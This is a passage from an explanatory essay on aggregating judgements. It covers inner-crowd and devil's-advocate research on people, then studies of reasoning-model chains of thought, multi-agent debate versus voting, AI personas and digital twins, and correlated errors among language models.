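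They then calculated how many different people's guesses must be averaged to match the accuracy of averaging several guesses from one person. The ranges below cover the three contests and different groups of players. Part of the gain came from learning, because people's later guesses were better than their first. The last column removes this effect by averaging each person's guesses in random order.

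| Guesses by one person | Number of people they are worth | Without learning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.44–1.66 | 1.34–1.41 |
| 10 | 1.63–1.96 | 1.43–1.49 |
| Unlimited | 1.59–2.06 | 1.46–1.57 |

Ten guesses by one person were worth less than one guess each from two people. Even an unlimited number would barely have matched two people.

### Three kinds of error

To explain this, van Dolder and van den Assem split the error in each guess into three parts. Shared bias affects everyone, and it was large in 2015, when the typical guess was 86% too high. Personal bias is one person's lasting tendency to guess higher or lower than other people. Noise is the part that changes from one guess to the next.

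Averaging one person's guesses cancels only the noise. Averaging different people's guesses cancels both the noise and the personal biases, though not the shared bias. If μ is the shared bias, τ² the variance of personal bias and σ² the variance of noise, then the expected squared error for t guesses by one person is

μ² + τ² + σ²/t

and for one guess each from T people it is

μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T

As t grows, the first expression approaches μ² + τ². The second reaches the same value when

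T = 1 + σ²/τ²

so this is the number of people that one person's unlimited guesses are worth. In the casino data, personal bias varied about twice as much as noise, which makes T about 1.5.

Suppose μ² is 1, τ² is 2 and σ² is 1. A single guess then has an expected squared error of 4. Averaging ten guesses by the same person reduces the error to 3.1, while averaging one guess each from two people reduces it to 2.5, and from ten people to 1.3. However many guesses one person makes, their average is no more accurate than that of 1.5 people. This limit is the same 1/r as in the effective number of votes, where r is now the correlation between one person's guesses.

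Waiting between guesses helps because some errors last for days but eventually fade. Someone who misjudges the width of the glass will probably repeat the mistake an hour later, but within a month she may have forgotten her reasoning and have to start again. Guesses that people entered together had a correlation above 0.8, and averaging two of them cut the squared error by 16–18%. For guesses more than five weeks apart, the correlation was about 0.5, and averaging cut the squared error by about 30%.

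Van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that the temporary part of the correlation halves roughly every eight days. Once it has gone, averaging can also cancel the errors that caused it, and the average of unlimited guesses from one person becomes as accurate as the average of single guesses from between 1.75 and 1.99 people. The players chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed from the others in ways that also affected the result.

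The contest may also have made one person's repeated guesses look more useful than they usually are. Everyone was shown the same container, so people could differ only in how they understood the task, what they saw and how good they were at geometry. Van Dolder and van den Assem expect personal bias to be larger, and repeated guesses to help even less, when people also have different information.

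Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* describes an informal survey of 6,942 readers that found a bigger gap. The survey asked readers to estimate a distance to Moscow twice. The correct answer was 2,486 km, and the average first guess was off by about 900 km. Averaging each person's guess with a stranger's reduced that error by about 200 km. Averaging a person's own two guesses did anything from reducing the error by 13 km to increasing it by 22 km, depending on the type of average and the treatment of outliers. These results come from only one question, so they can't show which of these figures is typical.

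### Assuming that you were wrong

If a second guess helps only when its errors differ from those of the first, people might do better by trying to think differently the second time. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. They then told half the students to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, consider whether those reasons made it too high or too low, and estimate again. The rest simply estimated again.

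Averaging a student's two estimates reduced the error by 0.3 percentage points without the special instructions and by 4.1 points with them. Averaging a student's first estimate with that of another student chosen at random reduced it by 7.1 points. Herzog and Hertwig conclude that a person's own second opinion, when formed using the instructions, is "worth half the opinion of another judge". About a quarter of the students who used the method became less accurate.

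Herzog and Hertwig also worked out when the average of two estimates is more accurate than the first. Suppose the correct answer is 100 and the first estimate is 110. The average is closer to the truth if the second estimate falls between 70 and 110. A second estimate of 80 is further from the truth than the first, but it errs in the opposite direction, so the average of 95 is closer than either. In general, the second estimate can miss by up to three times as much as the first, provided it misses on the other side.

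The advantage over plain repetition is less secure than these figures suggest. White and Antonakis reanalysed the data and found that about 20% of the plain second estimates repeated the first, compared with 1% of those made under the special instructions. When they measured accuracy in a way that didn't depend on the number of repeats, the advantage disappeared. Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, replied that people's reluctance to change their answers is a real obstacle and that a method deserves credit for overcoming it, but they accepted that the advantage depends on the measure of accuracy.

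Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, tried the same instructions on questions about animals, such as how long a red fox lives. The average of a person's two estimates was more accurate than the first only about 52% of the time, counting ties as half, and people without the instructions did no worse. By some other measures, people did better if they first estimated the answer for two similar animals they knew well. Consulting another person still worked better than asking oneself twice.

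One step in Herzog and Hertwig's instructions, asking people whether their first guess was too high or too low, may do harm. In nine experiments with 8,465 people, reported in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, Gaertig and Simmons (2021) asked some participants this question before they guessed again. It made them more likely to give a second guess that was more extreme than their first, in the same direction. On most questions the correct answer wasn't extreme, and the gain from averaging the two guesses shrank or disappeared, or averaging reduced accuracy. The gain grew only on questions with extreme answers.

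Gaertig and Simmons show how asking people whether their first guess was too high or too low could make their second guess less useful. Suppose the correct answer is 55% and a woman's guesses scatter around it with a standard deviation of ten points. Her first guess is 62%. If she guesses afresh, her second guess will probably be lower, and the average of the two will beat her first guess 64% of the time. But if she first asks herself which way she went wrong, she may realise that she doesn't know. If she then picks a direction at random and adjusts from 62%, the average will beat her first guess only 44% of the time.

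### Guessing as someone who disagrees

Philippe Van de Calseyde and Emir Efendić asked people to picture a friend with very different opinions and to answer as that friend would. In their first experiments, averaging this answer with the person's own was more accurate than averaging two ordinary guesses. They report in their Behavioral Scientist essay, *Tap into the Wisdom of Your ‘Inner Crowd’*, that imagining a friend who usually agrees was no better than guessing again. But Fiechter then reanalysed the data, allowing for the prompt to work better on some questions than on others, and found no overall improvement.

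Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2025), in *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, tested whether imagining a friend who disagrees improves people's estimates. They used 120 questions and, in the first two experiments, nearly 2,400 people. Imagining the friend made people's first and second guesses less alike. The correlation between them fell from about 0.75 to 0.33, and they landed on opposite sides of the truth roughly twice as often. But overall accuracy clearly improved in only one of the two experiments, because the prompt helped on hard questions and hurt on easy ones.

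This fits Herzog and Hertwig's arithmetic. If the truth is 50 and the first guess is 80, an imagined friend's guess of 30 brings the average to 55. If the first guess is 52, the same friend brings the average to 41. The better the first guess, the smaller the range of second guesses that would improve it. A person who disagrees with herself on every question will therefore make many of her good answers worse.

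To use the method well, then, people need to know which questions are hard. Van de Calseyde and Efendić ranked the questions' difficulty by how far first guesses were from the truth, which people don't know when they are guessing. They got similar results when they ranked difficulty by how much first guesses varied from person to person. That variation can be measured without knowing the answer, but only by asking several people.

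### Reasons instead of numbers

The ruler of the flooded towns also has to weigh reasons, and averaging doesn't help with that. Philosophers call it reflection when people ask whether they have good reasons for what they believe. Hilary Kornblith argued in 2012 that philosophers have overrated reflection, partly because people are bad at knowing why they believe things. In an experiment, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out a row of stockings, and shoppers chose the ones at the right-hand end four times as often as those at the left. When asked why, the shoppers mentioned the knit or the workmanship, but never the position.

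A ruler might likewise favour the embankment because an admired grandfather built one, while sincerely believing that the reason is cost. Ambardekar (2024) replies in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* that useful reflection doesn't always require such self-knowledge. A juror can ask whether the evidence supports a guilty verdict without asking what caused her own opinion. Similarly, the ruler can check whether the flood records support an embankment, whatever first made the idea attractive. This reply works for a lone reasoner as well as for a group.

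Kornblith also argues that reflection has little value unless it changes people's minds for the better, and that the psychological evidence suggests it often doesn't. Ambardekar accepts the requirement but answers that the evidence concerns people reflecting alone. Two people who disagree and ask each other for reasons are also reflecting, and Kornblith has not shown that this fails to change their minds for the better. Ambardekar takes no position on whether people who reflect alone meet the requirement, and doesn't claim to have proved that discussion is reliable overall. The ruler who argues only with itself is therefore left with little defence, although nobody in this exchange has refuted one.

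Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011, *Two to Tango*) ran four experiments in which people estimated quantities in pairs. People gave too little weight to their partner's estimate, especially when it was far from their own. But pairs became more accurate when they had to discuss the question and agree on a joint estimate. A person who argues with herself doesn't need anyone else's agreement, so she can drop an uncomfortable objection whenever she likes.

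An AI model may also work as the partner. The preprint *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people's inaccurate predictions* reports that these conversations improved predictions that were inaccurate to begin with. As with the imagined friend, disagreement seems most useful to people who start far from the truth.

### Appointing a critic

Organisations have long tried to get the benefits of disagreement by assigning someone to disagree. From 1587 the Catholic Church had an official, the devil's advocate, who argued against each candidate for sainthood. John Stuart Mill thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them, not just from their own teachers. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether it matters that the person arguing believes the argument.

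Nemeth describes the experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions*, in Spirituality & Health. In the first, groups of four sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed an injury claim by computer. Each participant favoured a low award (under $150,000) and saw messages that seemed to come from the other three, though the experimenters had written them in advance. Two of the three agreed with her. The third either agreed too, seemed to sincerely want a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments for a high award were the same in both cases.

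Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that one kind really agreed with the majority and that another believed what she was arguing, but didn't know what the third believed. The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced a devil's advocate, and the three kinds of devil's advocate did equally badly.

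The most surprising comparison is between the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate who was known to believe her case. They held the same opinion and used the same words. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked the devil's advocate to play a part. Nemeth suggests people treat a role-player differently because they know they can't change her mind.

But the "sincere" dissenter was an accomplice typing from a script. Because the script kept the arguments the same, the experiment shows what happens when listeners think a dissenter is sincere, but not whether sincerity itself improves the arguments. Outside the laboratory, a sincere dissenter might also look harder for evidence and think of better points, which this design doesn't test. The experiments also counted thoughts and solutions, which are signs of open-mindedness but don't measure whether anyone reached a more accurate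 conclusion.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, compared real disagreement with the use of a devil's advocate. They asked 201 employees and managers which option they preferred, then formed groups of three whose members either all agreed or split two to one. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. They then tested whether groups mainly sought information that supported the option they already favoured. Real disagreement did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did, partly because it affected how confident the groups were.

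Other research is more favorable to assigned critics. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk found that people made better judgements after hearing a devil's advocate than without one. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found that groups of middle managers also made better strategic decisions with a devil's advocate than when they sought consensus. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, write that past research shows similar benefits from dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose an alternative.

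These findings conflict less than they seem to. Schwenk compared having an assigned critic with having none, while Nemeth mainly compared it with having a sincere one, so an assigned critic can be better than no critic and still worse than a sincere one. The two also used different measures, and a devil's advocate might expose a bad plan without making anyone more inventive. A ruler with no honest opponents would probably benefit from appointing a devil's advocate, but not as much as from having honest opponents.

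Sincere disagreement also has drawbacks. *The paradox of team conflict revisited*, a recent meta-analysis, finds that teams with more conflict perform worse on average, even when the conflict is about the task rather than personalities or status. Some of those teams may quarrel because they are doing badly, so this doesn't show that dissent caused the worse performance. But it is a reason to doubt that adding dissenters will improve a real organisation as reliably as it improved Nemeth's groups, whose members never had to work together again.

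People can also make their self-criticism more serious. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Schlitz about an investment firm, Finchwood Capital. After deciding on a purchase, its staff spend several days writing the case against it, and then have to defend that case under questioning. Nemeth thinks this is "about as close as you could get" to real dissent without a dissenter. This is plausible, but we can't judge how close it gets from an anecdote about one firm.

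### Which limits would bind a machine too?

A machine could avoid some of these problems. People struggle to forget their first guess, which is why waiting a month helps, but a machine could give the question to a new sub-agent that had never seen the first guess. In the casino data, that would be like lowering the correlation from 0.8 to 0.5 without the wait, so that unlimited guesses from one person would be worth as much as single guesses from two people, rather than 1.25. A machine would also have no pride in an earlier answer unless its makers or its training had given it some.

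The weak effect of a devil's advocate also looks like a human limit. Nemeth's participants read the same arguments but responded differently because of what they believed about the person making them. A mind that judged the arguments by their content would have gained as much from the role-player as from a sincere dissenter. Nemeth also found that dissent improves people's thinking even when the dissenter is wrong, so the ruler wouldn't need to know in advance which sub-agent had the right objection, as long as it took all of them seriously, including those it had invented.

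The formula 1 + σ²/τ² applies to any reasoner, human or machine, whose errors consist of a lasting bias and some independent noise. It implies that a reasoner with less noise relative to its bias gains less from consulting itself. If the variance of a machine's noise were only a tenth of the variance of its lasting bias, the average of unlimited guesses from that machine would be only as accurate as the average of one guess each from 1.1 such machines with separate biases. Forgetting the first guess would not reduce the lasting bias. For that, the machine would need sub-agents with different lasting biases, and experiments are needed to test whether one AI model can produce them by voicing several viewpoints.

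A machine would not automatically know when to doubt itself. Arguing with an imagined opponent can improve a bad answer, but it can also make a good one worse. A mind that could always tell good answers from bad ones would have little need for the opponent.

Some disagreements also matter because the other person has different information. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision in which each member had facts that the others lacked. Members had to combine those facts to identify the best candidate, and dissent helped them do it. One member arguing with herself could not have supplied the facts that only the other two had.

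## Does one AI model gain by voicing several viewpoints?

People who argue with themselves gain a little, mainly because their second thoughts contain some different errors from their first. Some reasoning models, which are AI models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer, seem to argue with themselves too, without anyone telling them to. The text often reads like a conversation, with a proposed method followed by an objection and then a different attempt.

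### Voices in a chain of thought

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that these exchanges help explain why reasoning models do better than ordinary ones. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary chat models. Each reasoning model was built from the same base model as one of the chat models.

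Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read every chain of thought and counted four kinds of conversational behaviour: asking and answering a question, changing perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them. Adjusted for length, DeepSeek-R1's chains were about 35 percentage points more likely than the related model's to contain questions with answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. DeepSeek-R1 also showed more of these behaviours on harder problems.

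To count the voices, Gemini estimated how many perspectives a chain contained, described the personality and expertise of each, and assigned every word to one of them. In one chemistry problem, it found five voices in DeepSeek-R1's chain, including a sceptical one that rechecked assumptions. Kim and colleagues tested the method on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned 82% of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

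The researchers then tested whether the conversation improves the answers. In a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, they found a feature (a recognisable pattern of internal activity) that appears when someone in a conversation expresses surprise with words like "Oh!" They strengthened this feature while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. (One answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) Accuracy doubled from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four conversational behaviours became more common. Weakening the feature reduced accuracy to 23.8%.

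This doesn't prove that the conversation caused the improvement, because the feature might affect conversation and accuracy separately. The model also checked its results and abandoned failed attempts more often when the feature was stronger. The researchers' statistical estimate is that behaviors like these account for about a fifth of the gain.

A training experiment gives better evidence. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded it only for correct answers and correct formatting. They had first trained one version on dialogues in which several characters solved puzzles together, and another on monologues that solved the same problems. A third version got no examples. After 40 steps of reward training, the dialogue version was 38% accurate, the monologue version 28%, and the third 6%. The dialogues and monologues both reached correct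 answers, so the ten-point difference probably came from the conversational form. The third version also became more conversational during training, although it wasn't rewarded for that.

Training on dialogues rather than monologues helped this model learn faster, but the two versions finished with nearly the same accuracy. In a second model, Llama-3.2-3B, the advantage grew, and by step 150 the version trained on dialogues reached 40% accuracy, against about 18% for the version trained on monologues.

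Another reason for caution is that an AI did the scoring. Its counts of conversational behaviour agreed fairly well with a human rater's, but the evidence for its personality descriptions is weaker. Kim and colleagues also say their goal is "not to take sides" on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discussion. Either way, all the voices come from one model, so a false belief it has learned can affect them all. The puzzles also suit this kind of thinking because simple arithmetic shows whether an attempt has worked, whereas the ruler of the flooded towns can't check an objection to the embankment so easily.

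### Debate or a vote?

Engineers can also run several copies of a model, let them read each other's answers and ask them to reconsider. Early experiments found that such debates beat a single answer. But three copies answering in each of three rounds produce nine answers, and by Condorcet's jury theorem, a vote over nine answers could beat a single answer without any debate. A fair test therefore has to compare the debate with a vote over the same number of answers.

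*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting on seven sets of questions, using five copies of a model. The vote used only the five answers the copies gave before seeing each other's, so it had fewer answers than the debate, but it was still more accurate on average. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) ran a larger test with 23 small models, gave both methods nine answers, and found them almost equally accurate.

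| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, average of 23 models | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

For Choi and colleagues' study, the table shows whichever debate format had the best average for each model. In Ferreira and colleagues' test, the model processed 3.4 times as much text in the debate as in the vote, because its copies reread each other's answers in every round. Nearly all of the debate's benefit came from the first exchange.

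Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose each copy's opinion is an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for the wrong one, and the copy answers by drawing a ball at random. After each round, every copy adds a matching ball to its urn for each answer given, including its own. On average, five copies will give three right answers and two wrong ones, which brings each urn to nine right balls and six wrong ones. The chance of drawing a right answer is still 60%. Any single round can raise or lower that chance, but its expected value never changes, which makes the process a martingale.

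The theorem shows that a debate needs something that favours right answers over wrong ones. It doesn't show that good arguments are useless, because the copies in this model count answers and never weigh the reasons for them. Choi and colleagues tested this by keeping every correct answer fixed once a copy had given it. On a set of formal logic questions, accuracy after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. This method requires already knowing the answers, but the result shows how much a debate could gain from a good evaluator. When they used the majority's opinion in place of the correct answer, debate improved but still did not beat the vote on average.

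Real debates do correct mistakes. In Ferreira and colleagues' transcripts, copies changed from wrong to right about twice as often as from right to wrong. This fits the poor results for debate, because a copy that adopts the majority's answer often becomes more accurate without changing the outcome of the vote. Conformity can also do harm. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared copies of small models that debated with copies that each revised their answer alone. The debates used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text and were no more accurate. In the worst case, copies adopted the most common answer 85.5% of the time.

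Some versions of debate do better. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) gives the copies a memory of earlier problems and estimates of each copy's confidence, and it beat a vote over nine answers on all three models tested. But it still had trouble when most of the copies began with the same misconception. On economics questions of that kind, it and two other debate methods were right less than 10% of the time. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found a small average advantage for debate, with many gains and losses cancelling out.

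Ferreira and colleagues also gave the copies characters to play, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles. Teams with characters did worse than teams without them, which suggests that variety isn't what makes debate work. Teams of three nearly identical characters did worst of all, losing 7.3 percentage points on common-sense questions. Playing any character seems to lower a small model's accuracy, and variety among the characters seems to recover part of the loss.

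Larger models may not have this drawback. The largest of the 23 models did better with varied characters than with a plain vote on two sets of questions, though one model is weak evidence. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because the strongest ones get nearly everything right on such tests, which leaves little for debate to improve. These results don't show whether debate helps the strongest models on problems they find hard.

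The findings on debate are compatible with those on chains of thought because the studies made different comparisons. Kim and colleagues compared conversation with monologue within one line of reasoning, while the debate studies tested whether conversation between copies beat collecting more answers from the same copies. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, letting each copy reason at length by itself and then taking a vote worked best. A ruler with five sub-agents should probably do the same when a question has a definite answer.

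### When there is no answer to check

Many of the ruler's questions have no agreed answer, so researchers can't score a debate about them for accuracy, but they can check whether the debaters change their positions. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three AI models, including versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 questions about politics and society. Before each reply, the program told the model to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Models reported strong agreement in 71–96% of friendly replies, depending on the group, but in 10–19% of hostile ones. Yet when a model's first and final choices were compared, they were the same more than 90% of the time.

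Keeping an opinion isn't necessarily a mistake, and Qian didn't measure whether the debates led to better opinions. But when a ruler tells sub-agents to disagree and they do, this mostly shows that they follow instructions. Experiments with people also suggest that listeners respond less to a critic who was assigned to disagree than to one who sincerely disagrees.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compares groups of AI models with real citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public meet to discuss a policy. It tests 11 arrangements of leading models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 12 assembly topics, including climate policy, health care and a new bridge. Two of the arrangements mix models from different companies. Running each combination five times with each of three types of instruction gave 1,980 runs, each with five agents. In a third of the runs, the agents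 only answered a survey twice, as a baseline. In the rest, they held a two-round discussion between the surveys.

An automatic scoring system rated the discussions for qualities such as respect and giving reasons. The AI groups scored 2.94 out of 4, almost the same as the 2.98 for people in a European deliberative poll. But members of a group can be respectful and give reasons without learning from each other.

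Flechtner therefore also uses the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed to measure whether a group reasons consistently about an issue. Each member rates a list of considerations, such as "people should be able to stay near their old fields", and ranks the policy options. For every pair of members, the index compares two correlations: c, which measures how similar their ratings of the considerations are, and p, which measures how similar their rankings of the options are. The formula is

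index = 1 − 2 × (average of |c − p| over all pairs)

Suppose two governors largely agree on the considerations (c = 0.8) but rank the options differently (p = 0.2). The gap of 0.6 suggests that at least one of them hasn't connected reasons with choices as the other has. If the other two pairs among three governors have gaps of 0.2 and 0.1, the average gap is 0.3 and the index is 0.4. If discussion reduces the largest gap to 0.3, the average falls to 0.2 and the index rises to 0.6.

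The governors don't have to agree to score well. Two people who disagree as much about the considerations as about the options have a gap of zero. The index doesn't measure whether the group's choice is wise, so a group whose members all reason consistently from the same false assumption can get a perfect score.

The index rose by an average of about 0.10 in the human assemblies. In the AI groups it rose by about 0.03, which was within the margin of error, even when the instructions explained what good deliberation involves. The AI groups did best on practical questions such as the bridge. Discussion lowered the index on more contested questions, such as a Swiss health care reform and a Swedish policy on begging.

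The AI groups also started with only about a third as much diversity. Flechtner measured diversity as the average distance between members' survey answers, which was 18.8 for the human groups and about 6.5 for the AI groups. Discussion moved the people's answers slightly closer together and the AI agents' answers slightly further apart. Part of the initial difference may come from the study's settings, which removed nearly all randomness from the models' answers. But groups that mixed models from different companies reached only about 9.5.

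In a small pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner tried to correct this by giving each agent a persona, a written description of someone's values. The personas came from the survey answers of real assembly members, sorted into five typical outlooks for each topic. Diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index did not improve.

In the human assemblies, agreement grew on the considerations and grew more on the options, while among the personas it grew only on the considerations. Flechtner suggests that the personas adjusted their reasons to fit their preferences. They may also have conceded points politely while keeping their choices, much as Qian's models did. The pilot covered only three topics and two models, so it can't rule out that better personas or longer discussions would help.

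### What makes opinions more varied?

Personas may still help a ruler who only wants a wider range of opinions. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, tested this on seven models with 100 open-ended questions from real users. Another AI model extracted the separate opinions from each response, and Yao measured how much they differed in meaning.

One sentence naming an occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", produced most of the gain in variety on most of the models. Adding age, race and location didn't reliably increase variety, and on some models it reduced it. Raising the randomness of the output or asking for diverse perspectives made almost no difference. Using more personas widened coverage more than describing each one in greater detail. When Yao split 20 personas into four groups and compared the groups in pairs, about three-quarters of the kinds of opinion in each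 group were missing from the other.

Personas added less diversity of opinion when they could hear each other. Compared with using no persona, the most detailed personas increased the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 46% when each gave a single answer alone, by 82% when each answered follow-up questions in a private interview, and by only 15% in group discussions. However, after allowing for chance, about half the kinds of opinion from interviews were missing from discussions, and vice versa, so a ruler who wants broad coverage would do better to use both.

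Yao measured the range of opinions, but not how common they are among real people or whether they make sense. For example, a set of personas could include a farmer who wants to move the towns, but we couldn't tell from it whether 1% or 90% of real farmers want that.

### Standing in for particular people

Sometimes the ruler needs to know what particular people would say. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested whether AI agents could reproduce the discussions of 100 human groups. The groups had worked on a well-known logic puzzle about which of four cards they must turn over to test a rule. Shao created an agent for each participant, starting with the answer that person had given before the discussion.

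The agents agreed far more often than the people did. In the 45 groups where every human participant had spoken, the humans reached complete agreement 51% of the time, compared with 85% for the agents in the model's ordinary mode and 96% in its reasoning mode. Shao then replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "candle". In reasoning mode, nearly all the groups still reached complete agreement, but 74% of them agreed on a wrong answer. A ruler who simulated a town meeting this way might see a consensus that the real town would not reach and that could also be wrong.

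These agents gave up their starting answers easily, while Qian's models kept theirs. The tasks and models differed, but the source of the answers may also matter, because Qian's models had formed their own opinions and Shao had given the agents other people's answers. If models abandon other people's positions more readily than their own, a sub-agent that speaks for a farmer may drift back towards what the underlying model would have said.

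A digital twin is a more ambitious attempt to imitate someone. Researchers give a model a person's interviews or survey answers and ask it to predict that person's answers to new questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes some of the most favourable results. People don't always repeat their own answers, so the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by how consistently the person answered the same questions two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of her answers and her twin gets 66% of them right, the twin scores about 0.83. On questions from a large American social survey, twins based on interviews averaged about 0.83, and adding survey answers raised the average to 0.86.

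These scores are less impressive next to the 0.74 for models given only a person's demographic details. Much of a twin's accuracy about an individual therefore comes from patterns shared by people like her. The twins also did worse at predicting behaviour in economic games, scoring 0.66. Such games involve choices about money, so they may be closer than survey questions to what the ruler needs to predict.

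Other tests are less favourable. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins with their human counterparts across a wide range of subjects and found that they captured how individuals think only minimally better than models with an empty persona. The twins were somewhat better at sorting people, for example by how likely they are to agree with something, but barely better than a plain model at predicting whether a given person would support a particular policy, which is what a ruler would most want to know.

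A twin can also look accurate when its predictions reflect nothing specific to its subject. Suppose most people rate the embankment at 3 or 4 out of 5. A model that predicts 3.5 for everyone will have a low average error, but the ruler can't use it to find out which governor will object. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this problem in predictions of personality. Many models stayed close to what is typical of people in general. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, though a limited one.

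Simulated people may also understand only what they tell each other. *Mind or Message?* (2026) gave agents private priorities, which their partners tried to work out from a conversation. Agents correctly predicted what a partner believed about them 72.5% of the time, although the partner's belief was right only 51.2% of the time. Both agents seem to have relied on what was said. If a governor has never told anyone why she opposes the embankment, a simulation built from her public statements will probably miss the reason.

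### Ideas and verdicts

How much these failures matter depends on what the ruler uses the voices for. Park, Maciejovsky and Puranam (2025), in *Thinking with Many Minds*, propose using AI agents to help one person consider several perspectives. People find it hard to keep conflicting views separate and then combine them, but a machine can give each view its own agent. In their demonstration, three simulated executives disagree about a green technology. One cares about shareholders, another about moral duties to the environment, and the third doubts that the technology works. The executives don't need to resemble real people, because the aim is to explore arguments, not to predict what people will do. Park and colleagues demonstrate the method but don't test whether it improves decisions.

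This kind of voice widens the search for ideas, and the ruler can judge those ideas on their merits. If a sub-agent playing a farmer suggests a low embankment with payments for lost harvests, the plan may be excellent even if no real farmer would have proposed it. If a sub-agent playing a gamekeeper mentions burrows, someone can dig to check for them. Together, the results from Yao and from Ferreira and colleagues suggest using personas to produce ideas, preferably before the personas hear one another, and then judging the ideas without personas.

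Other voices are meant to represent someone else's judgement. If the same sub-agent reports that farmers would accept the payments, its report is useful only if real farmers would accept them. The ruler can't find that out by examining the scheme more closely, and adding more simulated farmers won't help if they all reflect the same model's assumptions about farmers. Flechtner similarly distinguishes AI as a tool that supports human reasoning from AI as a participant whose opinions count as evidence in their own right, and argues that only the first role is justified for current models.

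Suppose an AI model simulating a farmer tells a ruler that the payments are too low. The ruler can check this objection by recalculating the value of a harvest, but can't treat it as a real farmer's refusal. To learn whether farmers would refuse, the ruler has to ask some of them, and a digital twin built from their answers may need new interviews when the offer changes.

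## Do many AI models, or many copies of one, make separate mistakes?

All the voices of one AI model share its false beliefs. A ruler could try to avoid this by consulting models from several companies, or by consulting many copies of one model and hoping they vary enough by chance. Either plan brings the benefits of Condorcet's theorem only if the models or copies make mistakes on different questions. Researchers have measured how often this happens.

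### Nine models, about two votes

Kohli gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli simulated nine voters with the same error rates as the models but independent errors, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. The real majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On two other sets of sentences, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5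 percentage points.

People seem to do better. Kohli estimates that human panels were worth 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 votes on the three sets, against 2.2, 2.4 and 2.5 for the models. But the real gap may well be smaller. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels at random for each pair of sentences from the pool that the hundred people had given, which treats people as interchangeable. The scoring also favours people, because the correct answer is defined as the most common human label. A large human panel can therefore hardly ever be wrong together, while models that share a different but defensible reading are all marked wrong.

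### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the paper looks at questions that both models got wrong. On the leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random. On the other, where each question had three wrong options, they matched 60% of the time, compared with a third at random. Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since a well-designed wrong option can tempt anybody, and the comparison doesn't include people.

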